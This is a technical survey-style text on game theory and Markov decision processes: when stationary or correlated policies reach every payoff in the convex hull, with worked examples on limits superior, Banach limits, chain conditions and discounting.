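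A stationary policy matches the expected payoff of the original strategies but may produce a different distribution of realized payoffs. Suppose the players toss one coin before the first round, then play (C,D) for ever on heads and (D,C) for ever on tails. The expected long-run payoffs are (0.95, 0.9), the same as if they tossed a coin in every round. But after a single toss, one player averages 1.8 per round and the other 0.1 or 0, whereas tossing a coin in every round gives both players close to the expected amount in the long run. Aumann's supergame assigns no payoff to the single toss, because it requires the running averages to tend to the same vector with probability one. Whether payoffs are defined by expected averages or by Aumann's condition, they stay in the hull.

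### The bound as a set of lines

There is another way to see why strategies cannot escape the hull, and it does not mention frequencies. Choose any numbers c₁ and c₂, which may be negative, and score each joint action by c₁ times player 1's payoff plus c₂ times player 2's. Let M be the highest score of any joint action. No round can score more than M, so no average of rounds can either, however the players choose their actions and however much weight each round has. Every achievable payoff pair (x, y) therefore satisfies

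c₁x + c₂y ≤ M.

The points where the two sides are equal form a supporting line, which touches the hull and has all of it on one side. Each choice of c₁ and c₂ gives one such line. Conversely, a point that satisfies all of these inequalities must lie in the hull, because some line separates a closed convex set from any point outside it.

For a polygon, one line per edge is enough. The triangle of the example game consists of the points that satisfy

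18x + 17y ≤ 32.4,

15x + 2y ≥ 5.1,

x + 5y ≥ 1.8.

The first line runs through (C,D) and (D,C), the second through (C,D) and (D,D), and the third through (D,C) and (D,D). The players can never average (1, 1), because 18 + 17 = 35 is more than 32.4.

These inequalities also show that players who care only about a fixed weighted sum of their payoffs should always play the joint action that maximizes it. With equal weights in the example game, that joint action is (C,D), with a total of 1.9, and no lottery or use of the history can improve on it. With weights in the ratio 18 to 17, (C,D) and (D,C) tie, and so does every mixture of the two. Lotteries become useful when the players have a different goal, such as equal payoffs or the largest product of their gains.

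### Schedules that replace the lottery

Players can reach the same long-run payoffs without randomness, and if the weights are fractions, they can do so by repeating a cycle. The lecture note *Proof of the Folk Theorem* writes each weight as β(a)/γ, where β(a) is a whole number and γ is a common denominator. In each cycle of γ rounds, the players choose each joint action β(a) times. For the weights 90/219, 85/219 and 44/219, a cycle has 219 rounds, and each player's average is exactly 0.8 at the end of every cycle. The average may be off in the middle of a cycle, but the error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of rounds played.

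If the payoffs in the table and the target are fractions, the players can reach the target using weights that are also fractions. By Carathéodory's theorem, they can do this with a few joint actions whose weights are the only solution to a set of linear equations, and such a solution always consists of fractions. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* makes the stronger claim that the weights must be fractions, which is wrong when more than one lottery reaches the target. For example, a lottery that gives (C,C) a weight of 1/√2 and splits the rest between the other joint actions in the proportions 90 : 85 : 44 also gives (0.8, 0.8).

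Some targets need irrational weights. Only one lottery produces each point on the long edge, so if that lottery puts weight √2 − 1 (about 0.414) on (C,D), no repeating cycle hits the target. Sorin's 1992 chapter handles such cases with a sequence of cycles that approach the target. The players repeat each cycle for long enough before moving to the next. Aumann's 1960 paper states a general lemma that one can divide the rounds among the joint actions so that each gets exactly its weight as a long-run share, for any weights that add up to one. Aumann left out the proof as "not difficult".

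A simple rule provides one. In each round, the players choose the joint action that is furthest behind its target share. More exactly, before round t they compute

λ(a)·t − N(a)

for each joint action a with a positive weight, where N(a) is the number of times they have chosen a so far. They play the joint action with the highest result, and settle ties by an order they agreed on in advance.

With a weight of √2 − 1 on (C,D) and the rest on (D,C), the results before the first round are 0.414 and 0.586, so the players start with (D,C). Before the second they are 0.828 and 0.172, and it is the turn of (C,D). The first ten rounds are

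DC, CD, DC, CD, DC, DC, CD, DC, CD, DC,

where CD stands for (C,D) and DC for (D,C). After these ten rounds, (C,D) has had a share of 0.4. The sequence never settles into a cycle.

To see that the rule works in general, let k be the number of joint actions with positive weight, and call λ(a)·t − N(a) after round t the shortfall of a. Just before the players choose in round t, the k values of λ(a)·t − N(a) add up to 1, because the weights add up to 1 and the players have made t−1 choices. The highest value is therefore at least 1/k. Choosing that joint action lowers its value by 1, which leaves a shortfall above −1. The shortfalls of the other joint actions grow. So no shortfall ever drops to −1, which means no joint action is ever a full round ahead of its target.

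The shortfalls after each round add up to zero, so if none is below −1, none can be above k−1. After T rounds, the share of each joint action is therefore within (k−1)/T of its weight. This bound goes to zero as T grows, so the average payoffs tend to the target.

The rule also converges to the target much faster than a lottery. A player's average after T rounds misses the target by at most (k−1)/T times the difference between that player's highest and lowest payoffs. For player 1 and the three-way mixture that gives (0.8, 0.8), this bound is 3.4/T, or 0.00034 after 10,000 rounds. The lottery's typical error is then 0.008, more than twenty times as large.

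Tossou and colleagues use the same idea in their learning algorithm. To play a correlated policy, the two players keep their observed frequencies as close as possible to the policy's probabilities. They only need to agree beforehand on how to number the actions and the players, and then they need no public signal or messages. Sorin points out in the 1992 chapter that a fixed plan also lets everyone see at once when somebody departs from it, unlike a lottery that each player carries out in private. Under discounting, the players need different schedules.

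### When the averages never settle

The proof for the long-run average assumed that the running averages converge. Tossou and colleagues don't assume this and instead take a separate limit superior for each player. They state that if the two players can achieve a pair of values with any policy, they can achieve it with a stationary correlated policy. They prove that every point in the hull is achievable. They take the converse, that every achievable point is in the hull, directly from the definition of a convex hull, but it is false with separate limits superior.

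The example game is enough to show this. Let the players start with one round of (C,D), continue with 9 rounds of (D,C), then 81 rounds of (C,D), then 729 of (D,C), and so on, with each stretch nine times as long as the last. The players need no lottery for this, only a count of the rounds. Their average payoffs at the end of each stretch are:

| Rounds so far | Last stretch | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
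|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (C,D) | 0.10 | 1.80 |
| 10 | (D,C) | 1.63 | 0.18 |
| 91 | (C,D) | 0.27 | 1.62 |
| 820 | (D,C) | 1.63 | 0.18 |
| 7,381 | (C,D) | 0.27 | 1.62 |

The pattern continues for ever. At the end of a long stretch of length L, about L(1 + 1/9 + 1/81 + …) = 9L/8 rounds have been played, and about L(1 + 1/81 + …) = 81L/80 of them used that stretch's joint action. That action's share is therefore about (81/80)/(9/8) = 9/10, so the share of (D,C) swings between 0.1 and 0.9. Player 1's average peaks at 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 1.63, and player 2's peaks at 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62.

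Under their definition, the value of this policy is (1.63, 1.62), which adds up to 3.25 and is far outside the hull. Taking the lowest recurring levels instead gives (0.27, 0.18), which is outside the hull on the other side, since 0.27 + 5 × 0.18 is 1.17 and the same weighted sum is at least 1.8 for every point in the hull. No stationary policy has either pair of values.

At every date, the pair of actual running average payoffs lies on the long edge of the triangle, and the players never average 1.63 and 1.62 at the same time.

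Longer stretches make the discrepancy worse. If the ratio of each stretch's length to the combined length of all earlier stretches grows without bound, both limits superior are 1.8. Each player then appears to receive the highest payoff in the table, although different joint actions provide these payoffs. Tossou and colleagues look for the policy that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over 0.3. Under their definition, a policy with such stretches would give each player a gain of 1.5, compared with about 0.63 for the best lottery. The learning results still hold, because the algorithm and its benchmark use only stationary policies, for which the running averages converge.

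This problem arises from taking each player's limit superior before adding, because the players' averages can peak at different dates, and the sum of those peaks can exceed the limit superior of the summed averages. It does not arise for a single player, whose limit superior can never exceed the player's best payoff. It also does not arise for a fixed weighting of several players if their weighted averages are added at each date before the limit superior is taken. In the example, the total payoff per round never averages more than 1.9.

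One repair, which Aumann uses, is to define a payoff only when the running averages converge. The players' limits then refer to the same dates. But some strategies have no payoff under this definition, which makes it awkward to ask whether a player could gain by switching to one of them. In his 1961 paper, Aumann therefore requires convergence only for the plan the players are supposed to follow, and compares averages directly when someone departs from it. A coalition might count as better off if there is some chance that its members' averages are ahead by a fixed margin infinitely often, or only if they are certain to stay ahead from some round onwards. Aumann found that both standards lead to the same strong equilibrium payoffs. Sorin's 1992 chapter defines equilibrium similarly, with a limit for the plan and a limit inferior or superior for departures from it.

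Another repair is to evaluate every player's average along the same sequence of dates. Since the averages are bounded, there is always a sequence along which they all converge, and their limit lies in the hull. But the limit can depend on the sequence, so the players would disagree about which one to use. In the example, the ends of the (D,C) stretches give (1.63, 0.18) and the ends of the (C,D) stretches give (0.27, 1.62). Dates in between give any point on the long edge between these two, including (0.95, 0.9) for the dates at which the players have used both joint actions equally often.

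Sorin (1986), in *On Repeated Games with Complete Information*, applies a Banach limit to the expected running averages. A Banach limit L is a rule that assigns a number to every bounded sequence. It equals the ordinary limit when one exists, does not change when the first term is dropped, is nonnegative for sequences with no negative terms, and is linear, so that L(x + y) = L(x) + L(y). The limit superior is not linear.

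With a Banach limit L, the proof of the outer half works as before. Applying L to the share μ_T(a) of each joint action gives a number μ(a). These numbers are non-negative and, by linearity, add up to one. Also by linearity, applying L to each player's running average gives Σ μ(a) g(a). So the payoffs lie in the hull, and the stationary policy μ reproduces them. All players must use the same L, for the same reason that they must read their averages at the same dates.

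A Banach limit gives every pair of strategies a payoff, but the choice of Banach limit is still arbitrary and can change that payoff. Mathematicians can prove that Banach limits exist but cannot write one down. In the example, the payoff can be anywhere on the long edge from (0.27, 1.62) to (1.63, 0.18), depending on the Banach limit chosen.

Discounting with a common, fixed δ avoids this problem, since the discounted average always exists. But the problem returns if we seek a single payoff for very patient players by letting δ approach 1, because the discounted payoffs of the example schedule then keep moving back and forth along the long edge. The same problem arises in *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025), which studies strategies that remain an equilibrium for all sufficiently patient players. Some of these equilibria have payoffs that do not converge as δ approaches 1, so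 the paper defines a limit payoff using only equilibria whose payoffs converge.

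## Games whose state changes: when stationary policies still suffice, 1953 to 2026

In a repeated game, the players face the same payoff table in every round. Two fishing fleets that share a lake do not, because a large catch this year leaves fewer fish for the next. The hull theorem carries over to games with changing states if the players discount their payoffs, but they need a separate lottery for each state, such as each level of fish stock. With long-run average payoffs, the achievable payoffs still form a hull, but stationary policies may not reach all of its points.

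### States and the joint controller

Lloyd Shapley introduced stochastic games in *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, call his model the first general dynamic model of a game. A stochastic game is always in one of finitely many states, each with its own payoff table. In each round, the current state and the players' joint action determine their payoffs and the probabilities of the next state.

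Shapley studied two players with opposed interests and assumed that every round might be the last. Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley's Stochastic Games*, goes through the proof. If play ends with probability at least s after each round and no payoff is larger than M, the expected total is at most M/s. The risk of ending works like discounting, since a payoff in the next round is worth 0.9 times as much in expectation if the game continues with probability 0.9. Shapley proved that both players have optimal strategies that depend only on the current state. *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* later dropped the assumption that play ends and treated the special case in which one player is a dummy.

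As Neyman points out in *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games*, a stochastic game with a single player is a Markov decision process. To find out what several players can achieve together, one can treat them as a single controller who chooses the joint action in every state and collects one payoff for each player. The repeated game is the case with one state. A stationary joint policy assigns a lottery over joint actions to each state, and a deterministic stationary policy assigns a single joint action to each state. With ten states and four joint actions in each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, deterministic stationary policies.

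Suppose two players share a machine that can make only one player's product at a time. In state 1 it makes player 1's product, and in state 2 player 2's. In each round, the players jointly decide whether to stay or switch. Staying gives payoffs (1, 0) in state 1 and (0, 1) in state 2. Switching gives (0, 0), because converting the machine takes a round. Play starts in state 1.

### Discounting: one lottery per state is enough

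The proof for repeated games grouped the payoffs by joint action. With several states, one groups them by state and joint action. The state-action frequency μ(s,a) is the discounted weight of the rounds in which play is in state s and the players choose a:

μ(s,a) = (1−δ) Σₜ δᵗ⁻¹ · Pr(state s and joint action a in round t).

The payoffs of any strategies are then Σ μ(s,a) g(s,a), where g(s,a) is the payoff vector of joint action a in state s.

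In a repeated game, any non-negative frequencies that add up to one are possible. Here they must also be consistent with the way the state moves. Let b(s′) be the probability that play starts in s′, and P(s′|s,a) the probability that it moves from s to s′ after a. For every state s′,

Σₐ μ(s′,a) = (1−δ) b(s′) + δ Σₛ Σₐ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a).

The left side is the total weight of s′. The first term on the right comes from the first round, which has weight 1−δ. The rest comes from later rounds, where play reaches s′ by moving there from the previous round's state, and each round has δ times the weight of the one before. Adding these equations over all states gives T = (1−δ) + δT for the total weight T, so the frequencies add up to one without a separate condition. The possible frequencies are therefore defined by finitely many linear equations and the conditions μ(s,a) ≥ 0. They form a bounded set,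 so the set is a polytope, the higher-dimensional version of a polygon.

Any μ that satisfies these conditions comes from a stationary policy. In each state s with positive weight, the players choose a with probability

π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ μ(s,a′), with the sum over all joint actions a′ in s.

In states with zero weight, the players can do anything. The policy π has the frequencies μ because the state weights under π and those from μ both satisfy the equations above, which have only one solution. The difference between two solutions would equal δ times the result of applying one round of transitions to it. Transitions cannot increase the sum of its absolute values, and δ is below 1, so the difference is zero.

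With δ = 0.9, the players can always stay in state 1 and get (1, 0), or switch in the first round and stay in state 2 forever, which gives (0, 0.9). Suppose they want the midpoint, (0.5, 0.45). Averaging the frequencies of the two plans puts weight 0.5 on staying in state 1, 0.05 on switching in state 1 and 0.45 on staying in state 2. By the formula, they should switch in state 1 with probability 0.05/0.55 = 1/11 in each round and never switch back.

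Averaging the two policies themselves, by switching with probability 1/2, would give about (0.09, 0.82), because the players would soon leave state 1. This point is on the same line but much closer to the end player 2 prefers. In *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum study the reverse operation, which they call splitting. It expresses the frequencies of a randomised stationary policy as an average of the frequencies of simpler policies.

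Each corner of the polytope corresponds to a deterministic stationary policy. This follows from a counting argument like the one behind Carathéodory's theorem. Suppose that μ gives positive weight to k states. As long as no other state gets any weight, only the equations for these k states matter. If μ has more than k positive entries, some small shift of weight among them satisfies every equation, and so does the opposite shift. Then μ is the average of two other points in the polytope, so it is not a corner. A corner therefore has at most k positive entries, and each of the k states needs at least one, so the players choose exactly one joint action in each.

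Every point of a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and payoffs are linear in the frequencies. The achievable set is therefore the convex hull of the values of the deterministic stationary policies. For the shared machine with δ = 0.9, it is the triangle with corners (1, 0), (0, 0.9) and (0, 0), the last being the value of switching in every round. The players cannot achieve the one-round payoff (0, 1) because they need a round to get to state 2. The hull depends on the starting state and on δ.

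A theorem of David Blackwell leads to the same result by way of supporting lines. Score every round by a fixed weighted sum r of the players' payoffs, and let w(s) be the solution of

w(s) = maxₐ [(1−δ) r(s,a) + δ Σ P(s′|s,a) w(s′)], with the sum over the next states s′.

Neyman shows that the equation has exactly one solution, because its right side shrinks the distance between any two candidates by a factor of δ. Under any strategy, (1−δ) times the expected score of a round is at most w of the current state minus δ times the expected w of the next one. Discounting and adding these bounds cancels everything on the right except w of the first state, which is therefore the most any strategy can score. Players who always choose a maximising action reach this bound, so no history-dependent strategy can beat a deterministic stationary policy on any such score.

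According to Kallenberg's *Derman's book as inspiration* (2013), the linear equations date from 1960, when d'Epenoux used them to solve discounted problems by linear programming, which optimises a linear score under linear constraints. De Ghellinck and Manne did the same for long-run averages in problems where every deterministic policy keeps visiting all the states. No simple method of this kind existed until 1979 for problems where play can settle into different groups of states depending on the policy.

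### The long-run average and the shared machine

For long-run averages, the starting state drops out of the equations, and the weight of each state must equal the weight that flows into it:

Σₐ μ(s′,a) = Σₛ Σₐ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a), with all frequencies non-negative and adding up to one.

Cyrus Derman's 1970 book on Markov decision processes showed that a convex-hull result still holds when the state changes. From a given starting state, the long-run frequencies that arbitrary policies can produce are the convex hull of those that deterministic stationary policies produce. But the theorem does not guarantee that each point in that hull can be reached by a stationary policy.

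The shared machine shows what can go wrong. Suppose the players switch with probability p in state 1 and q in state 2, both positive. In the long run, the machine is in state 1 for a share q/(p+q) of the rounds, and the payoffs are

q(1−p)/(p+q) for player 1 and p(1−q)/(p+q) for player 2.

The two players' payoffs add up to 1 − 2pq/(p+q), which is less than 1. If p = q = 0.02, each player gets 0.49, and as p = q shrinks toward 0, the payoffs approach (1/2, 1/2). But at p = q = 0, the machine stays in state 1 forever and the payoffs jump to (1, 0).

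Stationary policies reach every pair of non-negative payoffs x and y with x + y < 1. The players spend the remaining rounds switching, half in each direction, so the frequency of switches from either state is z = (1−x−y)/2. They then need p = z/(x+z) and q = z/(y+z). At (1/2, 1/2), z is zero, so p and q are both zero and the players never switch. Any split of weight between the two states then satisfies the equations, which could not happen in the discounted case because δ was below 1. Stationary policies reach only the two ends of the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

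The players can reach the middle if they stay in a state longer on each visit, for example one round on the first visit, two on the second, three on the third and so on, with one round of switching after each visit.

| Visits so far | Rounds so far | Player 1's average | Player 2's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65 | 0.3846 | 0.4615 |
| 100 | 5,150 | 0.4854 | 0.4951 |
| 1,000 | 501,500 | 0.4985 | 0.4995 |

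Both averages tend to 1/2. The stays must grow without limit, or the players keep losing a fixed share of the rounds to switching. The stays must also remain short compared with the time already played, or the averages keep swinging, as they did with the ninefold stretches in the repeated game. The combined shortfall after T rounds is about √(2/T). The schedules for repeated games converge faster, with an error proportional to 1/T, because changing the joint action there loses no rounds.

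The example adds payoffs to one that Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2005) use in *On the Empirical State-Action Frequencies in Markov Decision Processes Under General Policies* to show that stationary policies can miss points on the boundary of the polytope. They also note that the expected frequencies are correct if the starting state is random, with equal odds, and the controller never switches. But the controller then spends the whole game in one state, so with the payoffs of the shared machine, one player would get everything and the other nothing.

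The failure arises only in the limit. With discounting, the policy that reaches the midpoint between the two extreme plans switches in state 1 with probability (1−δ)/(2−δ), which is 1/11 for δ = 0.9 and 1/101 for δ = 0.99. As δ approaches 1, this policy approaches the one that never switches, but its payoffs approach (1/2, 1/2).

### Chain conditions

Whether stationary policies reach the whole hull depends on which states recur. Under a stationary policy, the state follows a Markov chain, meaning the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current one. Once play enters a recurrent class of states, it never leaves the class and keeps returning to each state in it. All other states are transient, meaning play eventually leaves them for good.

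A problem is unichain if every deterministic stationary policy leads to a single recurrent class, possibly with some transient states. Kallenberg credits Derman with proving that stationary policies reach every point of the polytope in unichain problems. The starting state does not affect long-run payoffs in these problems. A repeated game is unichain because it has only one state. The shared machine is not unichain, because the policy of never switching makes each state its own recurrent class.

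Adding a little noise makes the game unichain. Suppose that after each round of staying, the machine still changes setting with probability 1/100. Never switching now gives (1/2, 1/2), a corner of the hull. The other deterministic policies give about (0.99, 0), (0, 0.99) and (0, 0).

However, Kallenberg cites a proof by Tsitsiklis that checking whether a problem is unichain is NP-complete, whereas it is easy to check whether the controller can get from every state to every other.

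A problem is weakly communicating if the controller can get from any state to any other, ignoring states that are transient under every policy. The original shared machine is one such problem. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that in these problems, for every point of the polytope, some policy reaches it from every starting state, and the frequencies converge with probability one. The probability that the frequencies are more than ε from the target after t rounds falls exponentially in ε²t. Stationary policies reach the corners and the interior of the polytope, but may miss other points on its boundary.

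Mannor and Tsitsiklis also show that, under any policy, the probability that the observed frequencies are more than a given distance outside the polytope falls exponentially with time. This holds without any condition on the chains.

In multichain problems, where different policies may lead to several recurrent classes, the gaps can be much larger. Suppose the players can convert the machine for player 2 but cannot convert it back. A stationary policy either never switches, which gives (1, 0), or switches with some positive probability in each round, which eventually leads to state 2 and gives (0, 1). Stationary policies therefore reach only these two points and cannot approximate (1/2, 1/2).

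The players can still get (1/2, 1/2) in expectation by tossing one coin in the first round and sticking with the result. Only one player then gets anything, so the outcome would not count under Aumann's rule that the averages must converge to the same payoffs with probability one. *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* shows that policies of this type, in which the controller starts with one stationary policy and switches to another at a random time, are enough in general.

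Kallenberg gives an example in which randomising once, in the first round, does better than any stationary policy. Play starts in states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/4, 3/16 and 9/16. From state 1 the controller must move to state 2 or 3, state 2 cannot be left, and in state 3 the controller can stay or move to state 2. The aim is to maximise the long-run share of state 2 without exceeding 1/2. A stationary policy that leaves state 3 with any positive probability eventually ends up in state 2 for certain, which exceeds the limit. A stationary policy that never leaves state 3 can reach at most 1/4 + 3/16 = 7/16, by always moving from state 1 to state 2. The best policy also moves from state 3 to state 2 with probability 1/9 in the first round and never afterwards, which adds 9/16 × 1/9 = 1/16, for a total of exactly 1/2.

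The balance equations for long-run averages are too weak for multichain problems because they do not include where play starts. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give an example with no decisions and two states that play can never leave. Any split of time between the two states satisfies the equations, but only one split is possible from a given start. Denardo and Fox had added a second set of variables in 1968 to track how probability moves between states before play settles down. For the one-way machine, the added variable is the probability y of ever switching, and the long-run shares of the two states are 1 − y and y.

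Derman noted in his book that nobody had treated the multichain case satisfactorily. Arie Hordijk and Kallenberg, who was looking for a doctoral thesis topic, took this up. In 1979 they showed how to obtain an optimal deterministic policy from the extended linear program. By 1984 they had proved that the program's solutions are exactly the achievable frequencies, and that each of these can be reached by a policy that depends only on the state and the round number and whose frequencies converge.

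When there are infinitely many states, the long-run frequencies of the states can add up to less than one. In *Markov Decision Problems and State-Action Frequencies*, Altman and Shwartz (1991) describe a process that moves from state 0 to 1, 2, 3 and so on, at a cost of 1 per round. Each state has a long-run frequency of zero, so the average cost calculated from the frequencies is zero, although the actual average is 1. They recover the hull of deterministic stationary policies by assuming that each stationary policy has one recurrent class, which it reaches in finite expected time, and that no policy lets the frequencies drift off to infinity.

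### Exact fronts and constraints in 2026

Luo and Pappas (2026), in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, describe the hull's Pareto front, where no objective can improve without another getting worse, for unichain problems with finitely many states and actions. They prove that the front is a connected surface of flat pieces with deterministic policies at its corners. The policies at neighbouring corners of the frequency polytope differ in exactly one state, so the controller can reach any point on the edge between them by randomising in that state alone. With K objectives, any rule that always prefers a lower cost has an optimum that mixes at most K deterministic policies.

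They also give the odds for the mixture. Suppose the target puts weight w on the first policy's payoffs and 1−w on the second's, and that the policies visit the state where they differ with long-run frequencies ν₁ and ν₂. In that state, the controller should follow the first policy with probability

wν₁ / (wν₁ + (1−w)ν₂).

On the machine that slips, never switching gives (0.5, 0.5), and switching only in state 2 gives (0.99, 0). The first policy spends half the time in state 2, and the second spends about 1 percent. To reach the midpoint of the two payoffs, the players should therefore choose not to switch in state 2 with a probability of about 98 percent, instead of 50 percent.

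Luo and Pappas apply their results to a sensor that must save energy while it reports to a distant receiver. Each corner of the front is reached by a threshold policy.

Their claim that the cost vectors of all policies form the hull is slightly too strong, because they define each average cost as a separate limit superior. Tossou and colleagues made the same error with payoffs, but here it doesn't change the front. Taking a limit superior can only raise a cost, so some stationary policy always does at least as well on every objective.

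Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, drop the unichain assumption. They maximise one long-run average while keeping another above a threshold, using only stationary policies. In weakly communicating problems the frequencies of these policies may form a non-convex set, which rules out the usual linear programming proof of strong duality. They still prove strong duality, so replacing the constraint with a suitable penalty for falling short of the threshold leaves the optimal value unchanged. The proof needs only that the set contains the interior of the polytope, so stationary policies get arbitrarily close to the constrained optimum, and that it contains the corners, where the optimum for any given penalty lies.

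On the original shared machine, suppose the players maximise player 1's payoff x subject to player 2's payoff y being at least 1/2. Under stationary policies, x can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 but never reach it. With a Lagrange multiplier of 1 on the constraint, the players maximise x + (y − 1/2), and the maximum is also 1/2, reached at the payoff pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality extends to multichain problems. It can fail, as it does in the one-way machine. Only (0, 1) satisfies the constraint, so the best stationary policy that meets it gives player 1 a payoff of 0. With a multiplier λ on the constraint, the Lagrangian is 1 − λ/2 at one available point and λ/2 at the other. The larger of these is always at least 1/2, so the dual value exceeds the best stationary payoff.

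### One policy for several starts or several models

All these results fix the starting state or its probabilities. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) studies what a single policy achieves from every starting state at once, with discounted costs. Blackwell's equation gives one best number for each state. With several objectives there is no single best number, so the paper uses the set of all value functions, each listing the expected cost vector from every starting state under one policy. It proves that this set satisfies a version of Blackwell's equation and is its largest solution.

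They warn that achievable vectors chosen separately for each state may not all be achievable by one policy. Suppose states A and B both lead to state C and pay nothing, and that in C the players choose between (1, 0) and (0, 1) in every round. With δ = 0.9, they can get (0.9, 0) from A and (0, 0.9) from B, but no policy that depends only on the current state and the round does both, because the players would have to remember in C where they began. The sets of achievable vectors at the separate states still satisfy an equation of their own.

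Feinstein and colleagues allow randomised policies because deterministic ones can miss efficient points. In one example, the controller moves left or right and then incurs a cost in one objective for ever. With δ = 0.9, the discounted averages are (0.9, 0) or (0, 0.9), and only a coin toss gives (0.45, 0.45). In a repeated game the players could alternate, but here the controller chooses only once.

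Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, point out that maximising weighted sums of the objectives can find every efficient policy if policies may randomise, but can miss some if they must be deterministic. For instance, in the running example of the repeated game, none of the four joint actions is better than (C,C) for both players, but (C,C) lies inside the triangle, so no weighted sum selects it.

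The hull result fails when the controller does not know the transition probabilities. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers such problems, in which a policy has to do well under several possible models. The policy's payoff under each model can be treated as a separate objective, but its state-action frequencies differ from model to model, so the formula for π may give different lotteries in the same state.

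Suppose that in model 1 action A gives 1 and lets play continue, while action B gives 0 and ends the game, and that in model 2 the actions swap roles. With δ = 0.9, always choosing A gives 1 in model 1 and 0 in model 2, and always choosing B gives the opposite. Choosing each with probability 1/2 in every round gives only 0.09 in each model, because the game soon ends. The payoffs of the stationary policies lie on a curve that falls far below the line between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so they do not form a convex set. Tossing a coin once to choose an action and then repeating that action gives an expected payoff of 1/2 in both models.

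History-dependent policies can even achieve payoffs outside the convex hull of those that stationary policies achieve. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, the controller chooses between two actions in a starting state, moves to a good state that pays 1 or a bad state that pays nothing, and then returns to the start. Suppose there are two possible models. In one, the first action always leads to the good state and the second to the bad state, and in the other the actions are reversed. With δ = 0.9, a stationary policy can get at most 0.474 in total over the two models, for example 0.237 in each. A controller who tries the first action once and from then on uses whichever action leads to the good state gets 0.474 in one model and 0.384 in the other.

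## Discounted and finite games without a shared lottery, from 1986

Players who share a public signal can reach every point of the hull whatever their discount factor, but without one, the points they can reach depend on how patient they are. Under the long-run average, players can follow a schedule and correct any imbalance later, because no single round affects the average. Under discounting, the first round has a weight of 1−δ. With δ = 0.1, that is 90 percent of the total weight, so players who follow a fixed sequence of actions always end up close to the value of a single joint action. In a game with a last round, players may run out of time to correct an imbalance.

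### Randomising separately in every round

Sorin's 1986 paper shows that N players who can randomise only separately can reach every payoff in the convex hull if they share a discount factor of at least 1−1/N. This threshold is 1/2 for two players, 2/3 for three and 0.9 for ten.

The proof starts from the payoffs that players can reach in a single round by randomising separately. These payoffs form a connected set, because the players can move between any two of them by gradually changing their probabilities. By Carathéodory's theorem, every point in a two-player hull is a weighted average of at most three joint-action values. Two points are enough if the average may also use payoffs from separate randomisation, because the set of those payoffs is connected.

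To see why, suppose two players cannot reach a hull point x in one round, and draw an arrow from x to each point they can reach. Because the reachable points form a connected set, the arrows cover an unbroken range of directions. If that range were narrower than a half-turn, some line through x would have all the arrows on one side, and x would be outside the hull. The range is therefore at least a half-turn, so two arrows point in opposite directions, and x lies on the segment between their tips. Werner Fenchel proved the general version, in which N points are enough for N players.

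So x = w·u + (1−w)·v, where u and v are payoffs that the players can reach in one round and w, the larger weight, is at least 1/2. If δ is at least 1/2, the first round has a weight of at most 1/2, so the players can aim for u in that round without giving it too much weight:

x = (1−δ) u + δ x′, where x′ = [(w−1+δ) u + (1−w) v] / δ.

The weights on u and v in x′ are non-negative and add up to one, so x′ is in the hull. The players make x′ their target from the second round on, split it the same way, and repeat this for ever. After T rounds, the remaining payoff has weight δᵀ, which tends to zero. With N players, the largest of the N weights is at least 1/N, so the step works whenever 1−δ is at most 1/N.

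The probabilities in this plan change from round to round but do not depend on earlier play. In the game from cooperative theory, two players get (1, 0) if both choose A, (0, 1) if both choose B, and (0, 0) otherwise. If they randomise separately in a single round, they can get at most 1/4 each. With δ = 1/2, they can get 1/3 each over the repeated game. In the first round, player 2 chooses A and player 1 chooses A with probability 2/3, which gives expected payoffs of (2/3, 0). From then on, player 1 always chooses B and player 2 chooses B with probability 2/3, which gives (0, 2/3) in each round. The first round has half the total weight, so the overall payoffs are (1/3, 1/3).

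Sorin's bound is the best possible. In his example, each of N players names a number from 1 to N. If everybody names j, player j gets 1 and the others get nothing. If the numbers differ, nobody gets anything. Suppose the target is 1/N each. These payoffs add up to 1, the most the players can get in total in any round, so they must all name the same number in every round. Without a shared lottery, they can only be certain of doing this if nobody randomises. The player whose number they name in the first round therefore gets at least 1−δ. If δ is below 1−1/N, this is more than 1/N, so the players can't reach the target.

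The same thing happens on the long edge of the running example, where the players can use only (C,D) and (D,C). At δ = 1/2 they reach the midpoint (0.95, 0.9) by playing (C,D) once and (D,C) in every later period. With a lower δ they cannot reach it, because the joint action they start with gets more than half the weight.

When δ is below 1/2, the achievable payoffs leave gaps everywhere along the edge. In the game with A and B, suppose δ = 1/3 and the players want payoffs on the edge from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The rounds have weights 2/3, 2/9, 2/27 and so on, and player 1's payoff is the sum of the weights of the rounds in which both choose A. The possible sums are the numbers between 0 and 1 that can be written in base 3 using only the digits 0 and 2. These numbers form the Cantor set, which contains infinitely many points but has zero length.

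More patience can also make some payoffs unreachable. In the same game, players with δ = 1/8 can reach (7/8, 1/8) by choosing A once and B for ever after, but players with δ = 1/4 cannot reach it. With δ = 1/4, the first two rounds have weights of 3/4 and 3/16. Player 1's payoff is at most 1/4 if they don't win the first round, at most 13/16 if they win only the first of the two, and at least 15/16 if they win both. The target of 7/8, or 14/16, lies between 13/16 and 15/16. It is reachable again from δ = 1/2 upwards, along with the rest of the edge.

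Such losses stop once δ is large enough for the players to reach the whole hull. Each target is then an average of a payoff u that they can reach in one round, with weight 1−δ, and a point y in the hull. More patient players can also start with u, because they give the first round less weight and can put the rest of u's weight into their next target, which stays in the hull. For two players, Sorin also proves that if they still cannot reach the whole hull after an increase in δ, the increase has given them at least one new payoff, even if it has taken others away.

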